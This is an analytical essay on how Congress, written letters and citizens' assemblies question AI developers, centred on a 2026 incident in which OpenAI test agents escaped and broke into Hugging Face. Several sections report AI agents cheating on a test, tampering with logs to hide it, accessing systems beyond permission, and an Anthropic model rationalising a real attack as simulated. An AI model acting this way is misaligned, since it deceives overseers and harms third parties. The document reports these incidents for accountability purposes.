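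The second refusal concerned the AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test in July. The agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 30 September a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

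Five outsiders testified instead, and they gave a lot of detail. Chris Painter, president of the testing group METR, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

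Those numbers are all specific, and OpenAI could contradict them from its own records if they were wrong. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly follow. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months," and explained that researchers had seen this in an OpenAI model the previous year.

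The other three were Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company. Gaudette told the senators that an AI system had helped someone attack the water supplier of Monterrey, Mexico, by quickly trying thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the supplier had changed its equipment's default passwords. This line-up fits what Ban and colleagues found about researchers as witnesses. The senators may have heard more facts than Altman would have given them, but outsiders could not explain on OpenAI's behalf why its managers had let the test run, or promise that the company would act differently.

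Altman had reasons to be cautious. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in, and his testimony could have become evidence in that case or another. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". Explaining how the agents got out might also help someone repeat the attack. A company with those worries could send its head of security with a lawyer, and say which questions the head of security would answer only in private. Other companies have sent specialists. Legis1 reports that in June, Google's head of threat intelligence, Sandra Joyce, told a House subcommittee about the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Her testimony was useful, though it was about criminals' actions rather than Google's.

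Legislators sometimes contribute to the problem by insisting that the chief executive testify. A famous witness attracts cameras, but Murati's answer to Stern showed that even a chief technology officer may not know what went into a model, or may be able to claim not to know. The engineer who first noticed the agents' messages would attract less attention but could probably answer more questions.

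No chief executive of a model developer appears to have testified to Congress between the September hearing and 5 December, though some have met politicians in other settings. In late July, just over a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Altman was in Washington to meet senators about its coming models, as Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), published the day before the hearing that Altman skipped, shows Zuckerberg and Elon Musk beside President Trump and the Speaker of the House after a meeting on AI. Senators may learn more in a private meeting than in public, but nobody else can check what they heard, and the executive can say something different to someone else.

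The minority party can do little about this. House Democrats called in August for AI chief executives to testify under oath, but they needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to make it happen (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). Senators from both parties had sent OpenAI written questions before the September hearing (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

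### Huang under oath

Huang eventually testified, and although Nvidia mainly makes chips, his testimony shows what Congress can get from a chief executive who appears. By December he was facing a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Members of a House committee questioned him in private for 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified under oath before the Senate Banking Committee.

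Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman, Tim Scott, that he regretfully believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The answer gets no point for novelty because prosecutors had already charged people with such smuggling. It mattered because it came from Huang, whose earlier remarks on smuggling had led two senators in March to ask the Commerce Department to investigate whether he had misled officials who were deciding on Nvidia's export licences (Reuters, 2026, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*).

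Huang was much more guarded about Nvidia's own conduct. He said it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". To prove he lied, a prosecutor would have to show what Nvidia believed about its customers and what Huang believed about Nvidia. When Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, he replied, "Not that I recall," according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

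An honest witness might speak in the same way. Nvidia's chips pass through computer makers and cloud companies before anyone uses them, and Huang told the senators that he often could not know who the final users were. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Still, these answers suggest that the threat of prosecution does more to deter outright lies than to make witnesses tell everything they know. A questioner can get past some of the hedging by asking what a witness's belief is based on and which document would confirm it.

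The private session may prove more productive than the public one. House members questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the day after Huang, and the committee wrote in its summary that the two men appeared to contradict each other on several points, as Wang (2026) reports in *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*. Senators with five minutes each don't have the hours needed to compare two witnesses in detail. But the committee had not released either transcript by the time of the Senate hearing, so the public had to rely on its account of the contradictions.

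The senators also made speeches. Pete Ricketts told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," which invites no answer. He then called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, who could say what Huang had told them. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). At the end, the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary in case he failed to appear two weeks later. The vote took moments, so the difficulty of issuing a subpoena can't be the main reason committees let AI executives stay away.

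### What hearings do besides getting answers

Defenders of hearings argue that the answer test misses much of their purpose. A hearing can also draw attention to a problem, put promises on the record and let people who have been harmed speak to legislators. The strongest example is Senator Hawley's September 2025 hearing on chatbots, where three parents testified. Two of them, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, had each lost a teenage son to suicide after the son's long conversations with a chatbot. Zuckerberg had declined to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), published by the senator's office.

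These parents had their sons' conversations, which few experts could have provided as evidence, although private citizens came near the bottom in Ban and colleagues' study. In a lawsuit against OpenAI filed three weeks before the hearing, the Raine family said ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to their son 1,275 times. OpenAI can check that number against its logs. It denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and a few hours of testimony could not settle that question, which needs a court with experts on both sides.

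The hearing's effect on the agenda is easier to see. Two days afterward, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, saying the testimony had clarified what evidence Congress needed. In October he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children. The next day Character.AI announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

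OpenAI also announced new protections for teenagers on the day the parents testified, including a system to estimate users' ages. The timing suggests that the company wanted something to show. But the lawsuit had already prompted OpenAI to promise parental controls two weeks earlier, and Reuters had published Meta's chatbot rules in August. The hearing was one of several sources of pressure, and nobody can say how much of the change would have happened without it.

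Promises made at hearings have limited value unless someone later checks them. Altman supported licensing in 2023 but opposed a similar idea in 2025, and no law bound him to his earlier position. The transcript at least lets anyone see the change, which would be much harder to prove from memories of a private dinner.

Letting injured people testify has value whether or not a company responds. Garcia and Raine had no say in what OpenAI or Character.AI did next, and most families in their position never get to address a senator. But testimony like theirs does not replace questioning the company. The parents could tell the subcommittee what a chatbot had written to their sons, but not how many other children had received similar messages or whether anyone at the company had seen them, and the people who could find out did not attend.

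## Do written questions from legislators get fuller answers?

Many legislators put detailed questions to companies in writing, because a senator with five minutes at a hearing can't ask for twenty dates. Any member can send written questions without waiting for a chair to call a hearing.

### How legislators ask in writing

Most written questions come in a letter. One or more members write to the chief executive, set a deadline and usually publish the letter the same day. After a hearing, members can also send a witness "questions for the record" about anything they had no time to ask. The committee prints the answers with the transcript, often months later. A committee holding an inquiry may publish a list of topics and invite written evidence from anyone. British parliamentary committees rely heavily on this evidence and publish most of it.

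In writing, a questioner can define terms, divide a question into parts and name the document that would settle it. A company with two weeks' notice can also ask its engineers, whereas Mira Murati, asked on camera whether Sora had learned from YouTube, could plausibly tell the reporter she wasn't sure. Anyone can then compare the company's reply with whatever it publishes later.

Those two weeks also give lawyers time to draft a reply that concedes as little as possible, and nobody can challenge it as it is given. At the Australian Senate's hearing, Meta's witness corrected a wrong answer in response to a second senator's question. The same correction could have taken weeks by letter. A company can also respond to a long list of written questions with one continuous account, leaving readers to work out which questions it skipped.

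A company can usually ignore a legislator's letter without breaking the law. Even a false reply may carry little legal risk, because the American law against misleading Congress covers investigations under a committee's authority, and a letter from individual members may not count as one. Questions for the record are part of a committee's business, so witnesses have more reason to answer them carefully.

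### Two earlier replies from OpenAI

In 2023 a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into large language models. OpenAI told the committee in writing that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression. Newspapers reported the statement in January 2024. It was plainer than anything Murati said about training data when Joanna Stern interviewed her two months later.

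OpenAI had a reason to be plain, because it was arguing that such training should be lawful and the admission supported its argument. It did not name the books or websites it had used, and naming them would have helped the people who wanted to sue it. The committee was not persuaded and concluded that companies should not profit from other people's work without permission or payment.

In July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent OpenAI 12 numbered requests after press reports about its safety and employment practices, including Kelsey Piper's on exit agreements. The senators first asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research (Sen. Schatz's office, 2024). They asked the company to describe the steps it was taking if so, or to state what percentage it did devote if not.

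Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI before the deadline. He repeated the pledge and said it had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. OpenAI had made the pledge in July 2023 while announcing a team that it had disbanded by the time the senators wrote. Readers could compare that announcement with Kwon's reply and judge whether the promise had changed.

The question was flawed because it asked for a percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI said yes, so it did not have to give a number. The 2025 transparency index showed that more than a year later, OpenAI still disclosed nothing on the subject.

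The senators also asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Around the time OpenAI replied, Altman announced that the company was negotiating such an arrangement with the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and the institute signed an agreement that August, and the institute tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December. That answer would earn all five points on the answer test, although the negotiations may have begun before the senators asked.

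### The letters of August 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which had reported an intrusion five days earlier. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and accessed other organisations' systems.

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, with answers due by 24 August. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reported 23 questions for OpenAI, while Casar's press release, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), put the number at "more than 23". Both are right, because the letter to OpenAI has 23 numbered questions with 33 lettered sub-parts (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). The letter to Anthropic has 17 numbered questions with 28 sub-parts (Rep.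 Casar's office, 2026). It has 22 signatures, seven fewer than the letter to OpenAI.

Many of the questions were well designed. Anthropic had said that its models wrongly believed the internet they had reached was simulated, a claim apparently based on the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. The letter cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had checked in any other way that the models held this belief. Anthropic would have found this doubt hard to dismiss because its own researchers had raised it.

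Other questions were weaker. Both letters asked the companies to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no engineer could honestly promise. Long lists of questions also make it easier for a company to answer the convenient ones and skip the rest.

### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. OpenAI's reply, dated 31 August, was a week late. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient and said it referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, an outside review and other companies' technical reports.

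OpenAI also told the members that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" and that it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Headlines focused on the shutdown plan, which OpenAI had already described publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). For now, people make the decision, pausing a model's activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm.

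Casar's follow-up to OpenAI lists nine matters as unanswered. But Casar was a critic of the company, and OpenAI had published a long technical report on 26 August, five days before it replied. The table therefore compares some of the questions with what the companies published and with the parts of their replies that Casar quoted or described. The numbers in brackets are the question numbers in the letters.

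| Company | Question | What the company disclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When did it learn of the break-in? (1) | It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day | Answered |
| OpenAI | Which models took part? (2) | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of it | Answered |
| OpenAI | What data did the models take, and what became of it? (1) | They took four private code repositories, some credentials and limited internal data; it did not say what became of them | Partly answered |
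| OpenAI | How many times had models reached the internet without permission? (4) | It described episodes in May but gave no total | Partly answered |
| OpenAI | What instructions and scoring incentives did the models have? (12) | It described them but did not release them | Partly answered |
| OpenAI | In which earlier tests had someone or something disconnected the monitoring? (8) | It neither confirmed nor denied the reported cases | Unanswered |
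| OpenAI | How dangerous had it rated these models under its own safety rules? (11) | It gave no rating | Unanswered |
| OpenAI | Had it told the police or any government agency? (21) | It named none | Unanswered |
| OpenAI | How often in the past year had models in internal use gone beyond their permissions? (13) | It gave no figure | Unanswered |
| Anthropic | Did it find the incidents only by reviewing its tests after OpenAI's disclosure? (1) | Yes; it began the review on 23 July, and the earliest incident was in April | Answered |
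| Anthropic | Had it tested the models' stated belief in other ways? (16) | It described follow-up experiments but said little about the results | Partly answered |
| Anthropic | Were these the only incidents? (13) | It had found three in 141,006 runs, but did not say which models and dates those runs covered | Partly answered |
| Anthropic | Had anyone warned it of the risk? (4) | It did not address the question | Unanswered |
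| Anthropic | How often in the past year had models in internal use gone beyond their permissions? (10) | It did not address the question | Unanswered |

Casar's list is a little harsh, because three of its nine items, on internet access, instructions and stolen data, look partly answered if OpenAI's report is counted. The other six belong on his list. Four of them are in the table, and the remaining two are whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action its models took and whether it would promise safeguards before pursuing AI that improves itself.

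Members of Congress had wanted to know how long OpenAI took to notice. In its report, OpenAI says its agents reached the internet on 8 July and that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days later. Those dates score four on the answer test, and would score five if someone with access to the company's records confirmed when it noticed.

The report also shows that an answer can depend heavily on what the questioner means by "notice". In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, and security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. After the June alert, the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led it to act sooner. This account is candid, and most of its detail would be hard to get from an executive in five minutes of questioning.

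But OpenAI (2026) had promised a technical report when it first disclosed the incident, almost three weeks before Casar wrote, so the letter deserves only limited credit for it. The members' questions may have influenced its contents, but nobody outside the company can tell.

A better test of the letters' power is whether they got answers that the companies had no plans to give. Both letters asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its permissions, and neither company gave a number. Counting may be difficult because the question covers everything from minor errors to serious break-ins, but a company could explain that problem and count only the serious cases.

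By Casar's account, Anthropic did worse than OpenAI. Casar (2026) wrote in the follow-up letter to Dario Amodei that the company had failed to fully answer most of the questions. Its reply did, however, include something that a company trying only to protect its image would have left out. One of Anthropic's models had recognised that its plan would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

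Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. A week after its reply, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was conducting an in-depth analysis, so some of the results Casar wanted may not have existed yet.

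OpenAI had admitted that its staff saw warning signs in May, so Casar also asked Anthropic in the follow-up whether anyone there, or at Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had seen anything odd before 23 July.

Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. No fuller reply from either appears to have become public.

### The warning nobody knew was missing

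Question 6 in the August letter was whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that it risked such an incident. It is not among the nine questions that Casar listed as unanswered on 2 September.

In a letter of 29 October, 20 House Democrats complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned two employees' warnings to executives (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The *New York Times* had reported that, months before the break-in, the employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

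OpenAI could argue that it left nothing out. The members asked about warnings of "such an incident", and a lawyer would probably read that as excluding a general complaint about monitoring. The members could have prevented this argument by asking whether any employee had raised concerns about how the company monitored models during tests, and by asking for copies.

The members learned what was missing only because somebody had talked to a newspaper. Readers of a written reply can see what a company chose to include, but can't recognise an omission unless they already know roughly what should be there. Reporters face the same difficulty in interviews, and a longer deadline does not remove it.

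The October letter also asked about three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, the kind of people most likely to fill such gaps. Before firing them, the company had reportedly found disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. The members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. The letter set a deadline of 13 November for answers to this and ten other sets of questions.

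### Why the companies kept the logs

Both August letters asked for the logs, the detailed records of what the models did. Neither company released them, and neither appears to have given a public reason. The Next Web's report on OpenAI's refusal doesn't mention one. Casar's follow-ups quote or describe other parts of the companies' replies but don't mention a reason either.

There are some possible reasons. The logs may contain other companies' passwords and data, as well as instructions that somebody could still use to exploit software flaws. They could also be evidence against the company. State attorneys general (2026) had told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law and asked it to preserve its records.

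These are good reasons not to put raw logs on the internet, which is what Casar's letters requested, but weaker reasons to stop congressional staff from reading them in private or to withhold a copy with the dangerous parts removed. OpenAI had already given outside reviewers supervised access to some of its records, so it could evidently share them on conditions. The members asked only for public release, which was the easiest request to turn down. They might have got further by proposing private access as an alternative and asking the companies to explain any refusal.

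### Letters with a committee behind them

Casar and his colleagues wrote as individual members of the minority party. Other letters came from people with more authority.

On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, said they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened. Such briefings are usually private, and if OpenAI gave this one, neither side appears to have published its contents.

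In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, opened an investigation and sent Altman 16 questions and a request for documents, due on 1 October. He accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Such records could show who knew what, which a polished public report may leave out.

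OpenAI had by then published so much about the sequence of events that other questions had become more useful. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) suggested asking why the company restarted its tests in early July, who authorised that, and whether anyone passed on what the team had seen in May. Those questions are short and factual, and the company's emails could confirm the answers. Hawley also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue", a question for courts and legislators that OpenAI could not answer by checking its records.

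Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent seven questions of his own, with answers due on 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee's remark, reported in *Time*, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of every such incident. He also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that researchers had just found on a German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Casar had asked in August whether OpenAI believed it had identified every unauthorised action by its models. The German website suggests that an honest answer would have been no, or at least that the public had not heard about all of them.

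OpenAI responded to the senators through the press. ABC News reported a spokesman's statement that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". The statement is true, but it does not answer questions about what the report had omitted. No reply to either senator appears to have become public by early December. Altman also declined to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September, the day before the answers were due.

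Anthropic did change its terms soon after a letter from one Democrat, Representative Josh Gottheimer. The company had given selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could find flaws in their own software, under agreements that limited what they could tell others. Gottheimer objected, and Anthropic announced exceptions so that participants could share urgent warnings. His office presents this as a response to the letter, although the company may have had other reasons. His request was narrow and easy for Anthropic to grant, and he did not ask the company to reveal anything about its own mistakes.

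### What a majority can do

In 2026 Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, so they held the committee chairs and most of the votes. Democrats could only request answers. As The Next Web pointed out when Casar's letters appeared, members of the minority could not convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena.

Hawley was in a stronger position because he belonged to the majority and chaired a subcommittee. But he too sent a letter rather than a subpoena, so OpenAI could miss his deadline without breaking the law.

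Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and will choose the committee chairs when they take control in January 2027. Ramirez, who co-signed the request for a briefing, would be a natural choice to lead the cybersecurity subcommittee. Blumenthal has been the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, whose chair can issue subpoenas without the other party's consent. Casar will gain less unless he becomes a chair, because other members of the majority still have to persuade a chair to act.

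Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and no committee will back his 16 questions unless a Democrat takes them up. Several Republicans wanted answers about the break-in as much as the Democrats did, so a new chair could plausibly issue a subpoena with bipartisan support.

A subpoena would not guarantee full answers. Companies can negotiate over its scope, claim that documents are privileged or go to court, and all of this takes months. If a company refused outright, President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. A House committee could ask the House to sue instead.

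The new chairs can use the 2026 letters and the companies' incomplete replies to decide which records to demand, beginning with the logs and any written warnings from staff. Companies would find it harder to answer a subpoena for those documents with a link to a blog post.

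## Can citizens' assemblies question AI developers?

A citizens' assembly can only ask for OpenAI's logs, whereas a new committee chair could subpoena them from January 2027. But assembly members can spend days on one subject, and they don't have to think about re-election. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 assemblies worldwide by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to urban planning. Few assemblies have dealt with AI, and none of those appears to have obtained new information from a developer.

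### From the lottery to the official reply

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into stages before, during and after the assembly. Members would question a developer during the assembly, but the organisers usually decide beforehand whether to invite one.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it | Could a developer face questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Organisers invite people at random, then draw the members from those who volunteer | The organisers | No |
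| Briefing materials | Members receive an introduction to the subject | The organisers, sometimes with an advisory group | In writing, if the organisers ask it for figures |
| Choice of witnesses | Somebody decides who will speak | Mostly the organisers; members may request a few speakers | This step settles whether any developer comes |
| Question sessions | Speakers give short talks and members question them | Members choose the questions; facilitators manage the time | Yes, in person |
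| Deliberation | Members discuss in small groups what they have heard | Members, with facilitators | Only if members can send follow-up questions |
| Recommendations | Members draft proposals and vote on them | Members | No, but they can record what a developer refused to tell them |
| Official response | The commissioning authority replies | The authority | Yes, if the authority takes up the unanswered questions |

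Members therefore have more control over the questions than over who answers them. The OECD's advice that members should choose some of the speakers helps only if they realise in time which witness is missing. Hardly anyone arriving at an assembly on AI could name the person who runs the safety tests at OpenAI or Google, so someone would have to tell members whom to ask for.

The experts around an assembly can have considerable influence on it. In autumn 2026 the Brussels regional government gathered about 65 residents to discuss responsible digital technology. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, explains that a "thematic observatory" of experts monitors the quality of both the content and the process. Two of these experts come from FARI, an AI institute run by two Brussels universities. They also advise the residents and help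 to analyse their proposals. This may well make the assembly better informed, but the same small group then influences both what the members hear and what happens to their proposals.

The official response often disappoints members. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. A recommendation that a government ignores at least stays on the public record, but nothing more will happen if a company ignores a question and the authority doesn't take it up.

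### Who a lottery leaves out

Suppose organisers draw names at random from the whole population and everyone they draw agrees to come. Each draw has a 95% chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the chance that a panel of 40 has no member of that group is 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13%. For a panel of 150, it is about 0.05%, or one in 2,200. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have no member in 67% of panels of 40 and 22% of panels of 150.

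Even when a group is present, it may be under-represented. A panel of 40 should have two members from a group that makes up 5% of the population, but about 40% of the time it would have one or none.

Organisers can prevent this with quotas, reserving two of the 40 places for the group and filling them by lottery from its volunteers. The group will then have two members, as long as at least two people from it volunteer.

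In practice most people don't volunteer. EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, organised an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to its final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted towards targets for age, sex, education and political leaning.

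Only about one in 40 of the people invited could therefore be chosen, and these volunteers differed from the people who answered the questionnaire as a whole. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers. Those who placed themselves at the right-hand end of the political scale made up 11% of those who answered and 7% of the volunteers. The weighting partly corrected this. In the final group, 37.5% had a university-level education and 8% were at the right-hand end.

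Quotas work only for characteristics that organisers think to measure. The Swiss organisers had no target for people who had lost work to AI, and very few of the 40 members were unemployed. Quotas also can't make volunteers typical of their category, since a 25-year-old who spends two weekends discussing AI may be unlike most 25-year-olds.

A small panel also cannot include every combination of characteristics. Four age groups, two sexes and seven cantons or parts of cantons make 56 combinations, more than the 40 places available. An older woman from a small canton may have nobody like her on the panel even if every quota is met. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes an EU research project whose researchers want organisers to take account of such combinations, known as intersectionality.

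Small panels are also unreliable guides to what the majority thinks. If the public were evenly divided on a question, a random panel of 40 would still split 24 to 16, or more unevenly, over a quarter of the time. This sampling error adds to Lafont's doubts about following a panel's verdict.

These faults matter less when a panel asks questions than when it votes. One call centre worker among 40 members has little influence on a vote, but may ask a question about call centres that no one else would think of. To get good questions, organisers might reserve a few places for people with direct experience of the subject, even if this made the assembly less representative of the population.

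### What the Swiss assembly heard

The Swiss members met over two weekends. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, introduced the technology on the first day, and the members then talked with two national politicians. On the second morning they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, an organisation that promotes technological expertise in Swiss politics. Members could question both. They spent most of the remaining time choosing issues and drafting proposals.

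The report lists no speaker from an AI company, though its list may be incomplete, and it does not record what the members asked. EPFL itself had helped build Apertus, an open language model that Swiss public institutions had released two months earlier, so in a sense the members heard from people who make AI. But the Apertus team publishes its training data, so the members had less to find out from it than they would have had from OpenAI.

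Public distrust gave the organisers a reason to leave the companies out. Only 10% of questionnaire respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 50% had little or none, while 57% had high trust in universities. But distrust is also a good reason to question a company, and the timetable would have allowed it. The members had 13 days between their two weekends, about as long as Greg Casar gave OpenAI and Anthropic to answer his letters. They could have sent a few questions to a developer after the first weekend and discussed the reply, or the lack of one, at the second.

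The members made 20 fairly demanding proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI. The audit body may matter most for getting information from developers, because it could eventually question them with more authority than the assembly had.

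No government had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to reply. The report presents the proposals as "a working basis" for further academic and political reflection. It mentions no official response.

### Assemblies with public backing

A much larger panel, the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, finished its work in Brussels a month before the end of 2026. It brought together about 150 people from all 27 EU countries for three sessions over three months. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, they made 23 recommendations and gave them to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy.

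AI was only one of about ten topics, along with media literacy and crisis preparedness. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that the panel grouped its proposals into four areas, including citizen participation through lifelong learning and critical thinking. Members working on that area had little reason to ask a developer about its safety tests. The Commission's announcement doesn't name any witnesses. It is too early to judge the official response, because only two weeks have passed since the last session.

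Two earlier panels dealt with AI alone. In late 2023, the People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the British public to a week of talks held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit, after which they presented their own recommendations. The members mostly attended events that other people had arranged. A group that makes up 5% of the population would also have no member on a random panel of 11 more than half the time. In early 2024, Belgium, which then held the EU Council presidency, invited 60 citizens to discuss European AI policy over three weekends. Both panels conveyed their members' views to policymakers, but neither seems to have established anything new about a company.

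Local assemblies can have more practical influence. Snohomish County, in Washington State, invited 40 randomly selected residents to consider how the county government should use AI. They met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county can change its own use of AI without any developer's permission. As a customer, it could also refuse to buy a product until the company answered the assembly's questions. One county is a small customer, but a company that wants to sell to many local governments might decide to answer.

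### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, want an assembly to do much more. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already proposed random selection as a way of governing AI. In September 2026 they took up a more specific problem, after Dario Amodei had called for AI models to improve more slowly and Sam Altman had agreed within hours. Both promised independent evaluators employee-level access to their systems.

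Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that AI companies can't simply agree to slow down. They describe one race among the companies and another between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the second race to justify the first, saying that if they slow down, China will win.

People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, which comes from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Every hunter would prefer a share of the stag, so they go after hares only when they doubt one another.

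An example with invented numbers illustrates how much trust this requires. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 3 to a company, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. The company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to keep its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9 to the power 4, or about 66%, which is just too low, so the company races. If each rival is 95% likely to keep its promise, the chance rises to 81% and the company slows down. The outcome could therefore change if companies knew modestly more about one another, even with no world authority to punish cheats.

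This works only if everyone would rather slow down together than win. If a company values being alone in front at 4, racing is its better choice whatever its rivals do, and reassurance will not help. Landemore and Tang are probably right that some executives would prefer a shared slowdown, since several have said so. It is much less certain that the American and Chinese governments would.

For reassurance, Landemore and Tang want both a way to verify what the companies are doing and a witness that all sides find credible. The evaluators could do the verifying, but the companies engage them and choose the thresholds for judging the systems, so a rival government has little reason to believe the evaluators. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

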